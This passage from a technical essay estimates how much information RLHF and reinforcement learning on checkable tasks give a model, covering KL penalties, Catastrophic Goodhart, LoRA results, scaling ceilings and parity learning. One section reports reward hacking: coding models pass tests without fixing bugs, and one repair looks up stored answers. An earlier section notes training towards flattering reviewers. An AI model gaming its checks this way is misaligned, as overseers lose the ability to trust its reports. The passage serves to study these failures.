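Real rewards aren't independent, since the reward models in this experiment learned something that carried over to new requests. The gains still grew only logarithmically. But all the comparisons came from one fixed model before optimisation began, and the theory assumes that nobody chooses comparisons based on earlier results. The staged search for a plan with 33 either-or decisions meets neither condition. Picking the best of eight plans takes seven pairwise comparisons and supplies three bits, so eleven rounds take 77 comparisons and supply 33 bits, whereas the formula would allow only 7.3 bits from 77 comparisons. Steinhardt and Habryka disagreed about whether real judgements allow such a search. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection of comparisons and tests with human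 judges to future work.

### Whether equal KL means equal danger

In an online discussion of RLHF, one participant remarked that reinforcement learning often produces sentences 30 or more nats from the baseline, while nobody will ever take the best of e^30, or about 10 trillion, samples. The contrast means little unless the figure is a KL divergence, because a pretrained model gives almost any particular 20-word sentence a probability below e^−30. Reaching a KL divergence of 30 nats, or 43 bits, by best-of-n takes about 29 trillion samples, which would cost $29 billion per answer at a tenth of a cent per sample. Reinforcement learning can go that far because each update starts from the model the previous one produced.

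The same participant doubted that the best of e^30 samples would be any safer than a model trained to the same distance. Another replied that training could be worse at equal distance, because it can break the link between score and quality. Suppose that both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. Choosing the top score out of 1,000 answers also raises quality, because high-scoring answers tend to be better. Training might instead change the model so that its answers score higher without being any better. Measured in standard deviations, the possibilities compare as follows:

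| Change with a KL divergence of 5.9 nats | Gain in score | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the best of 1,000 answers | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Training that reaches the exact optimum under a KL penalty | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Training that raises the score alone | 3.0 | 0 |

The exact optimum preserves the link because it reweights answers by score alone, so answers with equal scores keep their relative probabilities. Training that falls short of the optimum can break the link, but neither participant claimed to know how often this happens. One guessed, without much confidence, that RLHF would strengthen whatever produces true answers along with whatever produces highly rated ones, in which case RLHF would behave much like sampling.

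Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the true reward and to lower it. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results were much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true reward. They advise against using KL divergence to compare methods, because some changes to a model increase KL divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can transform behaviour with very little KL divergence.

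Even one method can give different results at similar KL divergences from the baseline. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a variant that rewards variety in the model's answers instead of penalising distance from the baseline. A model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimised severely, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters did not collapse straight away at similar KL divergences. KL divergence is useful for following one training run, but a developer can't assume that a safe limit from one run will be safe in another.

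### When a KL penalty fails altogether

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that for some kinds of error in the reward, keeping the KL divergence tiny offers no protection. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, the chance of exceeding t falls at least as fast as some exponential. In a heavy-tailed distribution it falls more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values are much more common.

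Suppose that the baseline model's scores are heavy-tailed, so that an answer scores above t with probability 1/t². A modified model raises this probability to 10/t but keeps the relative probabilities the same among answers above t and among the rest. The average score rises by about 10 points or more, because answers above t now contribute at least (10/t) × t = 10 points to it. The table compares the KL divergence of this change with that of the same change to a light-tailed distribution, where the original probability is e^−t.

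| Score t | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

When the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a model can therefore gain an arbitrarily large amount of it at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the baseline. If the extreme scores come from errors and the true value is light-tailed, the changed model gives its ordinary answers nearly all the time and a vastly overrated answer on rare occasions, so its average true value is almost the same as the baseline's. "Catastrophic" here means that the optimisation adds almost no true value, not necessarily that it causes a disaster.

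By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises the true value without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. They doubt that real reward models' errors are independent of the true value. The peaks in true reward that Gao and colleagues found also show that the theorem's assumptions don't hold for every reward model, because the true reward would otherwise keep rising.

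Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for high-scoring token strings. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the baseline model would write it with a probability of only about e^−1,340. A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the baseline and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

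The theorem for heavy tails shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that training will find them. Designers can also rule them out by capping the reward. Catastrophic Goodhart is therefore a reason to check the reward's tail and not to rely on the KL penalty alone, but it isn't a fundamental obstacle to supplying more useful bits.

### Formal limits on human feedback

Other proofs concern the feedback itself. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats a person as a communication channel in two stages: what the person wants shapes a judgement, and the judgement shapes a visible signal such as a vote. Each stage can lose information. If there are M equally likely targets, and the signal carries at most C bits about the right one, then

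chance of choosing the wrong target ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M.

With 1,024 targets and one comparison worth 0.22 bits, the error rate is at least 88 per cent. Cao stresses that this minimum doesn't depend on the size of the training dataset.

The conclusion rests on the assumption that each example has a new target, which the system must infer from that example's signal and context. This fits a chatbot inferring what a stranger wants from one ambiguous message, but not the teaching of one lasting set of values, because information from comparisons about the same target adds up. After 41 comparisons worth 0.22 bits each, the bound for 1,024 targets no longer rules out perfect success. Cao's analysis allows the total information about people's targets to grow in proportion to the number of examples.

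The channel model does give a real ceiling when reviewers can't perceive the difference that matters. In an early experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. If real and fake grasps look the same on video, votes based on the video carry no bits about which is which, however many people vote. Another camera angle could make the difference visible, so the ceiling depends on how the grasp is checked.

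Mistaken reviewers can create a similar ceiling. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers a small share of questions on which people's choices lean only slightly one way, and the direction of the lean reveals which answer is better. Suppose 1 per cent of questions are affected and the split is 55 to 45. A learner that can identify the affected questions can cut its expected loss to a tenth by drawing about 46,000 questions and asking people about the 460 affected ones. A smaller affected share or a weaker lean increases the number of questions needed, but enough questions will still reveal the better answer. If reviewers would favour the same answer whether or not it was better, however, the learner could not work out which answer was better from any number of votes.

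Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much N people and AI systems must communicate to agree on M separate objectives. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world. Agreement means that any two parties' expected values differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The parties are perfectly rational, and may have unlimited computing power. Even so, there are cases in which they must exchange a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

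M × N² × log(1/ε).

The proof gives each party a private number and defines the objective by their sum. If one party sends another t bits about its number, the recipient can estimate the sum to within ε with probability at most 2ε × 2^t. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, the parties therefore need t to be at least log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)). This requirement applies to every pair of parties and every objective, which gives the factors N² and M.

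For one person and one AI, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the minimum is 5.5 bits per objective. Ten thousand objectives would need 55,000 bits, or about 250,000 comparisons at 0.22 bits each. The minimum grows in proportion to the number of objectives, and is too large to supply only if there are astronomically many, such as one for every state of the world.

The number of states, D, is a more serious concern. Nayebi gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, but the number of messages it may need grows in proportion to D. A plan with 33 yes-or-no decisions has 8.6 billion possible states. Under further assumptions about how the parties communicate, Nayebi has since proved that the minimum number of messages also grows with D, and that it can grow exponentially with D for parties with limited computing power.

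These results describe the worst cases, where learning about one objective or state reveals little about the others. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) shows the extreme case, where the possible reward functions allow an unlimited number of independent preferences and no finite set of comparisons is enough to learn which answers are good. Whether human values are anything like that is an empirical question that the proofs don't address.

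### Pointing to values the model has already learned

Roger Dearnaley, an alignment researcher, replied to Nayebi that needing a lot of bits is less of a problem if pretraining supplies most of them. Human values may be large, complex and fragile, but if a model can work out almost all of them from its training text, feedback would only have to specify which parts of its knowledge the model should act on, as a short pointer gives the location of a large file.

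Nayebi answered that the lower bound still applies to pretraining, because a pointer is a compressed index into a large set of possibilities, and someone already has to settle the same ambiguities to build that index. The bound applies wherever the developer supplies the bits. Dearnaley agreed, but said that some bits are much easier to obtain than others, and that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10^15 bits, more than a network can store.

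That figure is too high if it means the information that text gives a trained model. At Chinchilla's final loss, 30 trillion tokens carry about 8 × 10^13 bits, most of them noise, and by Chinchilla's formula the learnable part is around a trillion bits. That is still ten million times Steinhardt's upper estimate of 100,000, so the correction doesn't weaken Dearnaley's argument. Nayebi is right about the total number of bits, but the total doesn't determine how much human feedback is necessary, as Dearnaley argues.

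The number of comparisons needed depends on how many possibilities pretraining leaves open. If the model has learned a million equally likely sets of values that it could act on, picking one takes 20 bits, or at least 90 comparisons at 0.22 bits each. If people had to convey 100,000 bits of values through comparisons alone, they would need at least 450,000 comparisons.

Even when a little feedback is enough to select a concept the model has already learned, it can select the wrong one. A pretrained model has probably learned both what is good for people and what people tend to approve of. These favour the same answer on most questions, so most comparisons don't distinguish between them. They differ when reviewers are mistaken or enjoy being flattered, and on those questions the reviewers' votes favour approval. More comparisons of the same kind would then train the model more strongly towards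 approval. Correcting this requires feedback from a source that doesn't share the reviewers' mistakes, such as an experiment that tests whether the answer they preferred is true.

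## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

A program can check the results of some tasks without human judgement, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known answer or running software against a set of tests. A long attempt usually receives only a pass or fail, so reinforcement learning on these tasks supplies very few bits of feedback for the computation it uses. Pretrained models still often improve a lot with this training, which raises the question of how many bits they need.

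### Training on pass or fail

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek documents one such training run. Starting from a pretrained model, it produced a model called R1-Zero without showing it any worked solutions. At each step the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Fixed rules then gave each attempt a reward for a correct result and for following the required format. The software turned the rewards for each question into advantages:

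advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts pass and, leaving aside the format reward, the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each pass has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes every token in the passing attempts more probable and every token in the failing attempts less probable. This is called a policy-gradient method. Over many questions, habits that help the model pass become more common, while irrelevant habits gain and lose probability about equally often. If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

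R1-Zero's pass rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, a gain of 2.3 selection bits per answer.

### Bits per attempt

If a model passes with probability p, a pass carries log₂(1/p) bits and a failure carries log₂(1/(1 − p)). The average is the entropy of the pass rate:

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

Showing the model a correct answer, as supervised training does, can convey log₂(1/p) bits every time.

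| Pass rate | Bits from a verdict, on average | Bits from a shown answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |

At a pass rate of one in 100,000, a shown answer carries 92,000 times as much information as a verdict. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) points out that this advantage disappears if someone has to find the answer by sampling from the same model. Finding it takes 100,000 attempts on average, and the verdicts on those attempts carry about 18 bits in total.

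One verdict can change billions of parameters, but it supplies at most one bit. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives a short proof. The direction in which an attempt would push the parameters depends only on the attempt and the current model, so the software could calculate it before receiving the verdict. The verdict determines only how far the parameters move along that direction, and whether forwards or backwards. The update therefore can't contain more information about the task than the verdict does.

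A group of K attempts can yield much less than K bits. The number of passes has K + 1 possible values, so it carries at most log₂(K + 1) bits, or 4.1 bits for 16 attempts. Knowing which attempts passed can raise this limit, but not if the question has only one right answer, because attempts that end in the same answer then get the same verdict. Sixteen attempts contain at most 16 different answers, and either one of them is right or none is. That makes at most 17 possibilities, so the limit is again 4.1 bits. If the attempts contain only three different answers, the limit is 2 bits.

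DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts, or 5.3 million attempts, so pass/fail verdicts could have supplied at most 5.3 million bits. If every question had only one right answer, the 332,800 groups of 16 attempts could have supplied at most 1.4 million bits. Both figures are well above the 100,000 bits at the top of Steinhardt's range. But even the larger is only about 1/13,000 of the 70 billion bits supplied, by the strictest count, in pretraining a model of Chinchilla's size.

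### Bits per token

In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord compares the information in each verdict with the number of tokens needed to get it. DeepSeek's first R1 model used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem, and a version released in May 2025 used about 23,000. At more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, a model receives less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that an attempt at a software task that takes a person an hour or more uses about a million tokens, so the model would receive at most about a millionth of a bit per token.

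These figures are 30,000 to 3 million times smaller than the 3 bits that a token of text reveals in pretraining, and 800 to 80,000 times smaller than the 0.08 bits per token that a model learns, as estimated from Chinchilla's loss curve. Ord hypothesises that the scarcity of bits may limit the breadth of what models learn more than the depth. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, whereas reinforcement learning mostly improves the skills that developers choose to train.

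A constant gap means each bit takes more computation, but the total still grows in the same way with the number of bits. The total grows faster if attempts get steadily longer during training, as R1-Zero's did. If their length rises in proportion to the number of steps, total computation rises with the square of that number, so ten times as many verdicts require 100 times as much computation. This is faster than proportional growth, but far slower than doubling with each bit.

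Verdicts also supply little information when the model rarely passes. Raising a pass rate from one in 100,000 to one in two takes 15.6 doublings. Each verdict carries less than a tenth of a bit until the pass rate reaches about 1.3 per cent, which happens after the first ten doublings. If every doubling takes a similar amount of learning, verdicts supply few bits for most of the training. Developers therefore use pretraining or worked examples to raise the pass rate first, and choose tasks that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Self-play in Go automatically provides a mix of wins and losses.

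### How small a change is enough

Several experiments have tested how much a model has to change to benefit from this training. Many use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them called an adapter. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the smallest adapter, of rank 1, multiplies a column of 4,096 numbers by a row of 4,096, so it has 8,192 numbers to train, compared with the matrix's 16.8 million.

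Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, and found that rank-1 adapters reached the same peak scores as training all the weights. Small adapters also matched full training for Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger and generally harder set. The company had expected this after estimating how many bits training could supply. On MATH, about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each could supply at most 320,000 bits, and the adapter had 3 million parameters. This was more than enough capacity, so the comparison doesn't establish how much smaller the adapter could have been.

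*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went much further. They used the model's own weights and random numbers to build a few fixed patterns of weight change, and trained only the strength of each pattern. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved after reinforcement learning on hard maths problems. AMC is another American competition, and the average covers six tests.

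| Parameters trained | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 78.2 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters gave two-thirds of the average gain from training all 7.6 billion. In a separate experiment on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, reinforcement learning raised the same model's score from 76 to 91 per cent with 13 parameters and to 95 per cent with 120. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83 and 84 per cent with the same numbers of parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained to copy solutions also has to learn their exact wording, which takes more capacity than a small update has.

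The gain on GSM8K may overstate the improvement in mathematics. In its results for training on hard problems, the paper includes a GSM8K score of 88.2 per cent for the same untrained model, taken from another study. Some of the 15 points may therefore come from the prompt or the answer format. The result also varies between models. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a version specialised in mathematics, 196 parameters gave only 29 per cent of the gain from full training.

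The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Setting those bits at random would produce exactly this model once in 2^208 tries, so choosing it takes at most 208 selection bits. The researchers also picked the best of seven learning rates, which adds at most 3 bits. The verdicts on the 90,000 training attempts could have carried tens of thousands of bits, so most of that feedback was redundant or wasted.

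Counting bits of selection among answers instead of among models gives a much larger number. Suppose the original model has a 76 per cent chance of solving each of 10,000 new problems. It would solve 91 per cent of them by luck about once in 2^1,100 tries, while the trained model does so routinely. A change of about 200 bits in the model can therefore produce more than 1,000 bits of selection among answers. As in Wentworth's password example, the small update brings out an ability that was already largely present.

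Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, used no gradients. They added random noise to a pretrained model's weights thousands of times, tested each altered model on a small set of problems, and combined the best models' answers to new problems by vote. With 5,000 random changes to a 7-billion-parameter model, the method was competitive with policy-gradient training on an arithmetic puzzle. Their comparisons gave each method the same amount of training computation, and most used a vote among 50 altered models. Choosing the best 50 out of 5,000 takes only 6.6 selection bits per model, and choosing the single best takes 12.3.

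Some of this gain came from better formatting, and having 50 models vote took 50 times as much compute as running one. But Gan and Isola also found that helpful changes are more common in larger pretrained models and extremely rare around untrained weights.

### Whether a few well-aimed bits suffice

The experiments support a common reply to the pessimistic counts. On this view, a strong pretrained model needs only a small change to do the task well, so a few relevant bits are enough. Every verdict concerns success at the task, whereas most bits in pretraining concern details such as exact wording.

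The guessed-feedback bound helps test this claim. Better-aimed feedback can't reduce the minimum number of feedback bits, but it can help training get closer to that minimum. Pretraining reduces the minimum because it raises the chance that training succeeds with guessed verdicts. If one random change in 5,000 produces the desired model, about 12 bits could be enough. In that case, R1-Zero's training could waste most of its 5.3 million verdicts and still succeed.

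The bound also shows where the reply fails. A table that assigns one of 1,024 arbitrary codes to each of a million names contains 10 million bits. If a model has never seen the table, the chance that 5.3 million pass/fail verdicts will teach it the whole table is at most one in 2^4,700,000, however well targeted they are. A text that listed each name's code would contain all the necessary bits.

Supervised experiments show a similar distinction. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, added one trained vector to each layer of a model and used the same vectors for every input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, this raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 per cent, about the same as an ordinary adapter's 74.5. Because the vectors don't vary, only the original model can distinguish one input from another. Keeping only the part of an ordinary adapter's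 effect that was the same for all inputs preserved 85 per cent of the gain on these tasks, compared with 74 per cent on arbitrary rules, such as a letter cipher, which the model has to learn from the new data.

Some of what a pretrained model lacks can come from computation rather than feedback. AlphaGo Zero found strategies that no human text had given it, and a program with unlimited computation could have worked them out from the rules of Go alone. A shortage of feedback bits therefore doesn't prove that reinforcement learning can only bring out abilities the model gained in pretraining.

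### Richer feedback

A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but developers can use richer feedback. If a program is scored by how many of 15 tests it passes, there are 16 possible scores, so each score carries up to 4 bits. This scoring also gives partial credit.

Finer scores don't always help. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) defines the "bit-equivalent" of a level of reward as the least information about the environment that an agent needs to achieve it on average. If there are only eight possible actions, the bit-equivalent is at most 3 bits, even if each action's reward has infinitely many informative digits.

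Zhu and Van Roy also show that how fast useful information grows depends on the structure of the task. If there are infinitely many options and their values are unrelated, the useful information after T trials is at most log₂ T bits, so each further bit requires twice as many trials. If instead every action combines many yes/no choices, each of which raises or lowers the reward by a fixed amount, an algorithm can gain useful information in proportion to the number of trials. This is still possible with a pass/fail reward, provided that each good choice raises the chance of a pass.

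Step-level feedback can supply more bits per attempt. If a checker marks each decision in the 33-decision plan as right or wrong, a single attempt reveals the whole solution, because the learner can reverse every decision marked wrong. More generally, *sft v rl* proves that T yes/no marks can carry up to T bits. However, a checker that can judge the steps is difficult to build. DeepSeek chose not to use neural networks to score R1-Zero's steps or answers, because it had seen models exploit such networks in large-scale training.

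Text feedback can also carry more information than a verdict. An error message that names one of 1,000 lines and one of 16 kinds of fault carries up to 14 bits. The model can use the message to correct its program during the attempt, but a standard policy-gradient update uses only the final reward. Thinking Machines notes that the model might learn much more from each attempt if it were also trained to predict its observations.

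Another option is to use a stronger model as a teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an attempt and the teacher gives probabilities for each token, which the student learns to match. An attempt of 10,000 tokens yields 10,000 signals instead of one. *Iterative RandOpt*, a post from MIT, notes that if a pass/fail checker replaces the teacher, the method becomes policy-gradient training on only the successful attempts. The extra bits come from the teacher, so someone has to train the teacher first, and the student may learn the teacher's mistakes.

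### Ceilings as computation grows

Whatever the feedback, developers want to know how far more training will take them. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied this in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI processor). They described the pass rate on new problems with an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

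Here C is the computation used, R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling and B is the steepness. Training achieves half of the possible gain when C reaches C_mid. If B is 2, it achieves 80 per cent at twice C_mid and 94 per cent at four times C_mid.

The study's longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. The fitted ceiling on the best method's success rate was 0.61, so about 39 per cent of attempts would still fail however long training continued.

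Other choices raised the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the method. Allowing attempts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling, as did larger batches of questions. A much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning computation. Results also improved when the researchers ignored questions on which all attempts got the same verdict and dropped those that the model already passed 90 per cent of the time. The entropy formula suggests this should help, because verdicts on such questions carry little or no information.

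According to *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), the data, the quality of the checker and the length of the context can change the ceiling, while the training formula and the order of the tasks mainly affect how quickly a model approaches it. However, Khatri and colleagues found in their early experiments that a different training formula raised the ceiling considerably. Once they had combined all their improvements, removing any one of them made little difference to the ceiling.

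A ceiling is also hard to estimate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) argues that nobody can identify it reliably without continuing a run until the curve flattens. The paper instead fits a straight line to the pass rate against the logarithm of computation. Models with a lower pretraining loss reached higher pass rates after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more text improved faster. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that both kinds of curve fit well and predict maths results reliably up to about twice the computation used for the fit. Predictions for coding and planning were less consistent.

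A straight line like this means that every tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of percentage points. If it adds 10 points, going from 20 to 40 per cent takes 100 times the computation, and going from 40 to 80 per cent takes 10,000 times. Each of these doublings is one selection bit, so the computation needed per bit seems to rise steeply, as Habryka would expect. But if some problems need vastly more bits than others, the average can follow a straight line even when the computation each problem takes is proportional to the bits it needs. Researchers would have to track the pass rates of individual problems to settle the question.

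### Checkers that reward wrong answers

Automatic checkers avoid some of the biases of human reviewers, but they also accept some wrong answers, which training then rewards. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tested 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests for judging fixes. Rajan asked AI models to write fixes that would pass the tests without solving the problem. On 22 per cent of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found a fix that passed but behaved differently from the correct one. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 58 per cent.

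Those models were trying to fool the tests. To measure how often ordinary training rewards wrong work, Rajan examined 873 successful attempts from an open coding model's training data. In 19.4 per cent of them, the repaired program behaved differently from the correct one in a case that the task described. Many of the differences were harmless, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9 per cent of the 873 to be wrong. With a second AI reviewer, the estimate was 6.4 per cent if both had to judge a repair wrong and 10.5 per cent if one was enough. The figure for another training set was 5.4 per cent. One of the wrong repairs detected the random numbers used in the tests and returned answers from a stored table. No human reviewed these cases, so the exact rates are uncertain.

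Repeated sampling doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but training can increase it, because each update makes successful exploits more likely. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the rate at which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B exploited the tests rose from 4 to 41 per cent over a supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 3 per cent after the supervised stage to 17 per cent after reinforcement learning. The exploitation also carried over to a different set of programming tasks, where 5 to 40 per cent of the solutions that passed the visible tests looked like exploits.

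Better checkers reduce reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies training in which the checker is a language model that scores medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria. A weak checker agreed with a panel of reference judges 76 to 82 per cent of the time, and a strong one 92 per cent. Training with the strong checker led to less exploitation, but throughout training answers still gained credit for some criteria that the panel judged they had not met.

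Developers can also remove particular loopholes. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models copied solutions from a project's saved history or from leftover copies of its code, so the researchers deleted these and protected the test files. Rajan produced new tests that caught 290 of 324 wrong repairs in the first training set while accepting the correct ones. Such tests also need checking, since 62 per cent of the AI-written tests in an earlier part of the study rejected the correct repair. Training a model to have good values beforehand is no substitute for these measures. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that models given such training still exploited tests after reinforcement learning on exploitable tasks.

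An exploit may need very few bits of selection to become typical. If a model uses an exploit in one of every 1,000 attempts and it always passes, ten bits are enough. Those bits raise the checker's pass rate but contribute nothing to the designers' goal. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's attempts are right and 1 per cent are successful exploits, and training changes these figures to 30 and 50 per cent. The pass rate rises from 11 to 80 per cent, a gain of 2.9 bits, but the share of right answers gains only 1.6 bits. If the exploit instead spreads to 90 per cent of attempts and right answers fall to 5 per cent, the pass rate gains 3.1 bits while the share of right answers loses one bit.

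## Tasks that give no partial credit

If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, training can supply ten bits of selection by reinforcing the successes as they appear. On some tasks successes are far rarer, and no failed attempt looks closer to success than any other. These tasks are the most likely to pose an obstacle that money and engineering can't remove. Habryka gave reversing a hash function as an example in 2022.

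### Inverting a hash function

A hash function turns any input into a short string of bits that looks random. The widely used SHA-256, for example, returns 256 bits. Checking a guess at the input means hashing it and comparing the outputs, which takes a fraction of a microsecond. But the outputs don't show whether a wrong guess was close, because changing a single bit of the input changes about half of the output bits, with no visible pattern.

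The best general method known is to try the possible inputs one after another. At ten billion tries a second, finding a 33-bit secret takes less than a second, while finding a 100-bit secret takes up to four trillion years. A large quantum computer could halve the exponent, but the work would still grow exponentially with the secret's length. Nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible, but cryptographers assume it is because decades of attacks on the best designs have failed.

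If the checker reported how many bits of each guess were right, flipping one bit at a time would reveal a 100-bit secret in about 100 guesses. Partial credit alone would make the number of guesses needed grow linearly with the length of the secret instead of exponentially.

A real learner has the information it needs to find the secret but lacks a fast way to use it. A 256-bit hash almost certainly matches only one 100-bit secret, so a learner with unlimited computing power could work out the secret without any verdicts from the checker. In the guessed-feedback argument, that learner's p₀ would be 1.

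Inverting a hash is possible in principle, but the number of guesses required grows exponentially with the length of the secret, which makes it impractical for a 100-bit secret. The task is also unusual, because cryptographers design hash functions so that a wrong guess gives no hint of the right one. A failed drug or a faulty program usually leaves some evidence of what went wrong.

### Learning parity from gradients

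Parity is a simple task that gives no partial credit, though it wasn't designed that way. The learner sees strings of d bits, each labelled by whether the number of 1s in some hidden subset of positions is odd or even, and has to work out the subset. Suppose the subset is the first two positions, and the learner's rule uses the first three. The rule is wrong whenever the third bit is 1, which is half the time, so it does no better than a coin toss. The same is true of every other wrong subset.

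Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, has the same problem. Suppose there are three input bits, with 0 written as +1 and 1 as −1, so that the parity of a subset is the product of its bits. A model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, with all weights starting at zero, and the loss is half the average squared error. The initial gradient for w₁ is minus the average of x₁ × target over the eight possible inputs, and likewise for the other weights.

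| Hidden subset | Target | Gradient for (w₁, w₂, w₃) |
|---|---|---|
| First bit only | x₁ | (−1, 0, 0) |
| Second bit only | x₂ | (0, −1, 0) |
| Third bit only | x₃ | (0, 0, −1) |
| Any of the other five | 1, x₁x₂, x₁x₃, x₂x₃ or x₁x₂x₃ | (0, 0, 0) |

The gradient is the same for five of the eight subsets, so training can't distinguish between them. With 30 bits, only 30 of about a billion subsets would give this model a signal.

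A larger network spreads its sensitivity over more subsets, but the total is limited. Let g(x) be the rate at which the network's output on input x changes with one parameter. With squared error, only the average of g(x) × target in that parameter's gradient depends on the target. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of these averages, added up over all 2^d parities, can't exceed the average of g². Hence

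average over targets of (average of g × target)² ≤ (average of g²)/2^d.

For 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically 1/32,768 the size of g. For 100 bits, the ratio is about 10^−15, far below the rounding error of the arithmetic used in training.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) proved a bound of this kind for any network architecture. They also trained networks large enough to represent every parity. Learning became harder as the number of bits grew, and at around 30 bits the networks still did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

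Kearns proved a closely related result earlier, in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*. It concerns learners that can't examine individual examples and can only ask for averages over all of them, accurate to within some tolerance τ. Such learners can't learn parity efficiently. The squares of a query's correlations with the 2^d parities sum to at most 1, so any one query has a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² of them. For all the others, the same uninformative answer is accurate enough. Ruling out most of the parities therefore takes on the order of τ² × 2^d queries. With 100 bits and averages accurate to one part in a million, that is about 10^18 queries.

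But parity is easy for a learner that looks at individual examples. Each labelled string gives one linear equation about which positions belong to the subset, so slightly more than 100 examples usually determine a 100-bit subset, and a computer can solve the equations in about a million steps. Averaging destroys this information. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) therefore points out that the 2017 result doesn't prove that training on small batches must fail, since the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on individual examples. Solving the equations no longer works if some labels are wrong, and Kearns knew of no efficient algorithm for that case.

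### Labels for the intermediate steps

Supplying the intermediate steps removes the difficulty even for ordinary gradient descent. To find the parity of eight bits, one can combine them in pairs, then combine the four results in pairs, then combine the last two. Kim and Suzuki (2024) prove in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that a small transformer can learn any parity in a single gradient step if the training data include the correct result of every such combination. The number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than d².

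The model only has to find which two earlier values to combine at each step. There are 2,016 pairs among 64 input bits, compared with 1.8 × 10^18 subsets of 32 bits. The useful part of the gradient therefore shrinks roughly as 1/d² instead of exponentially.

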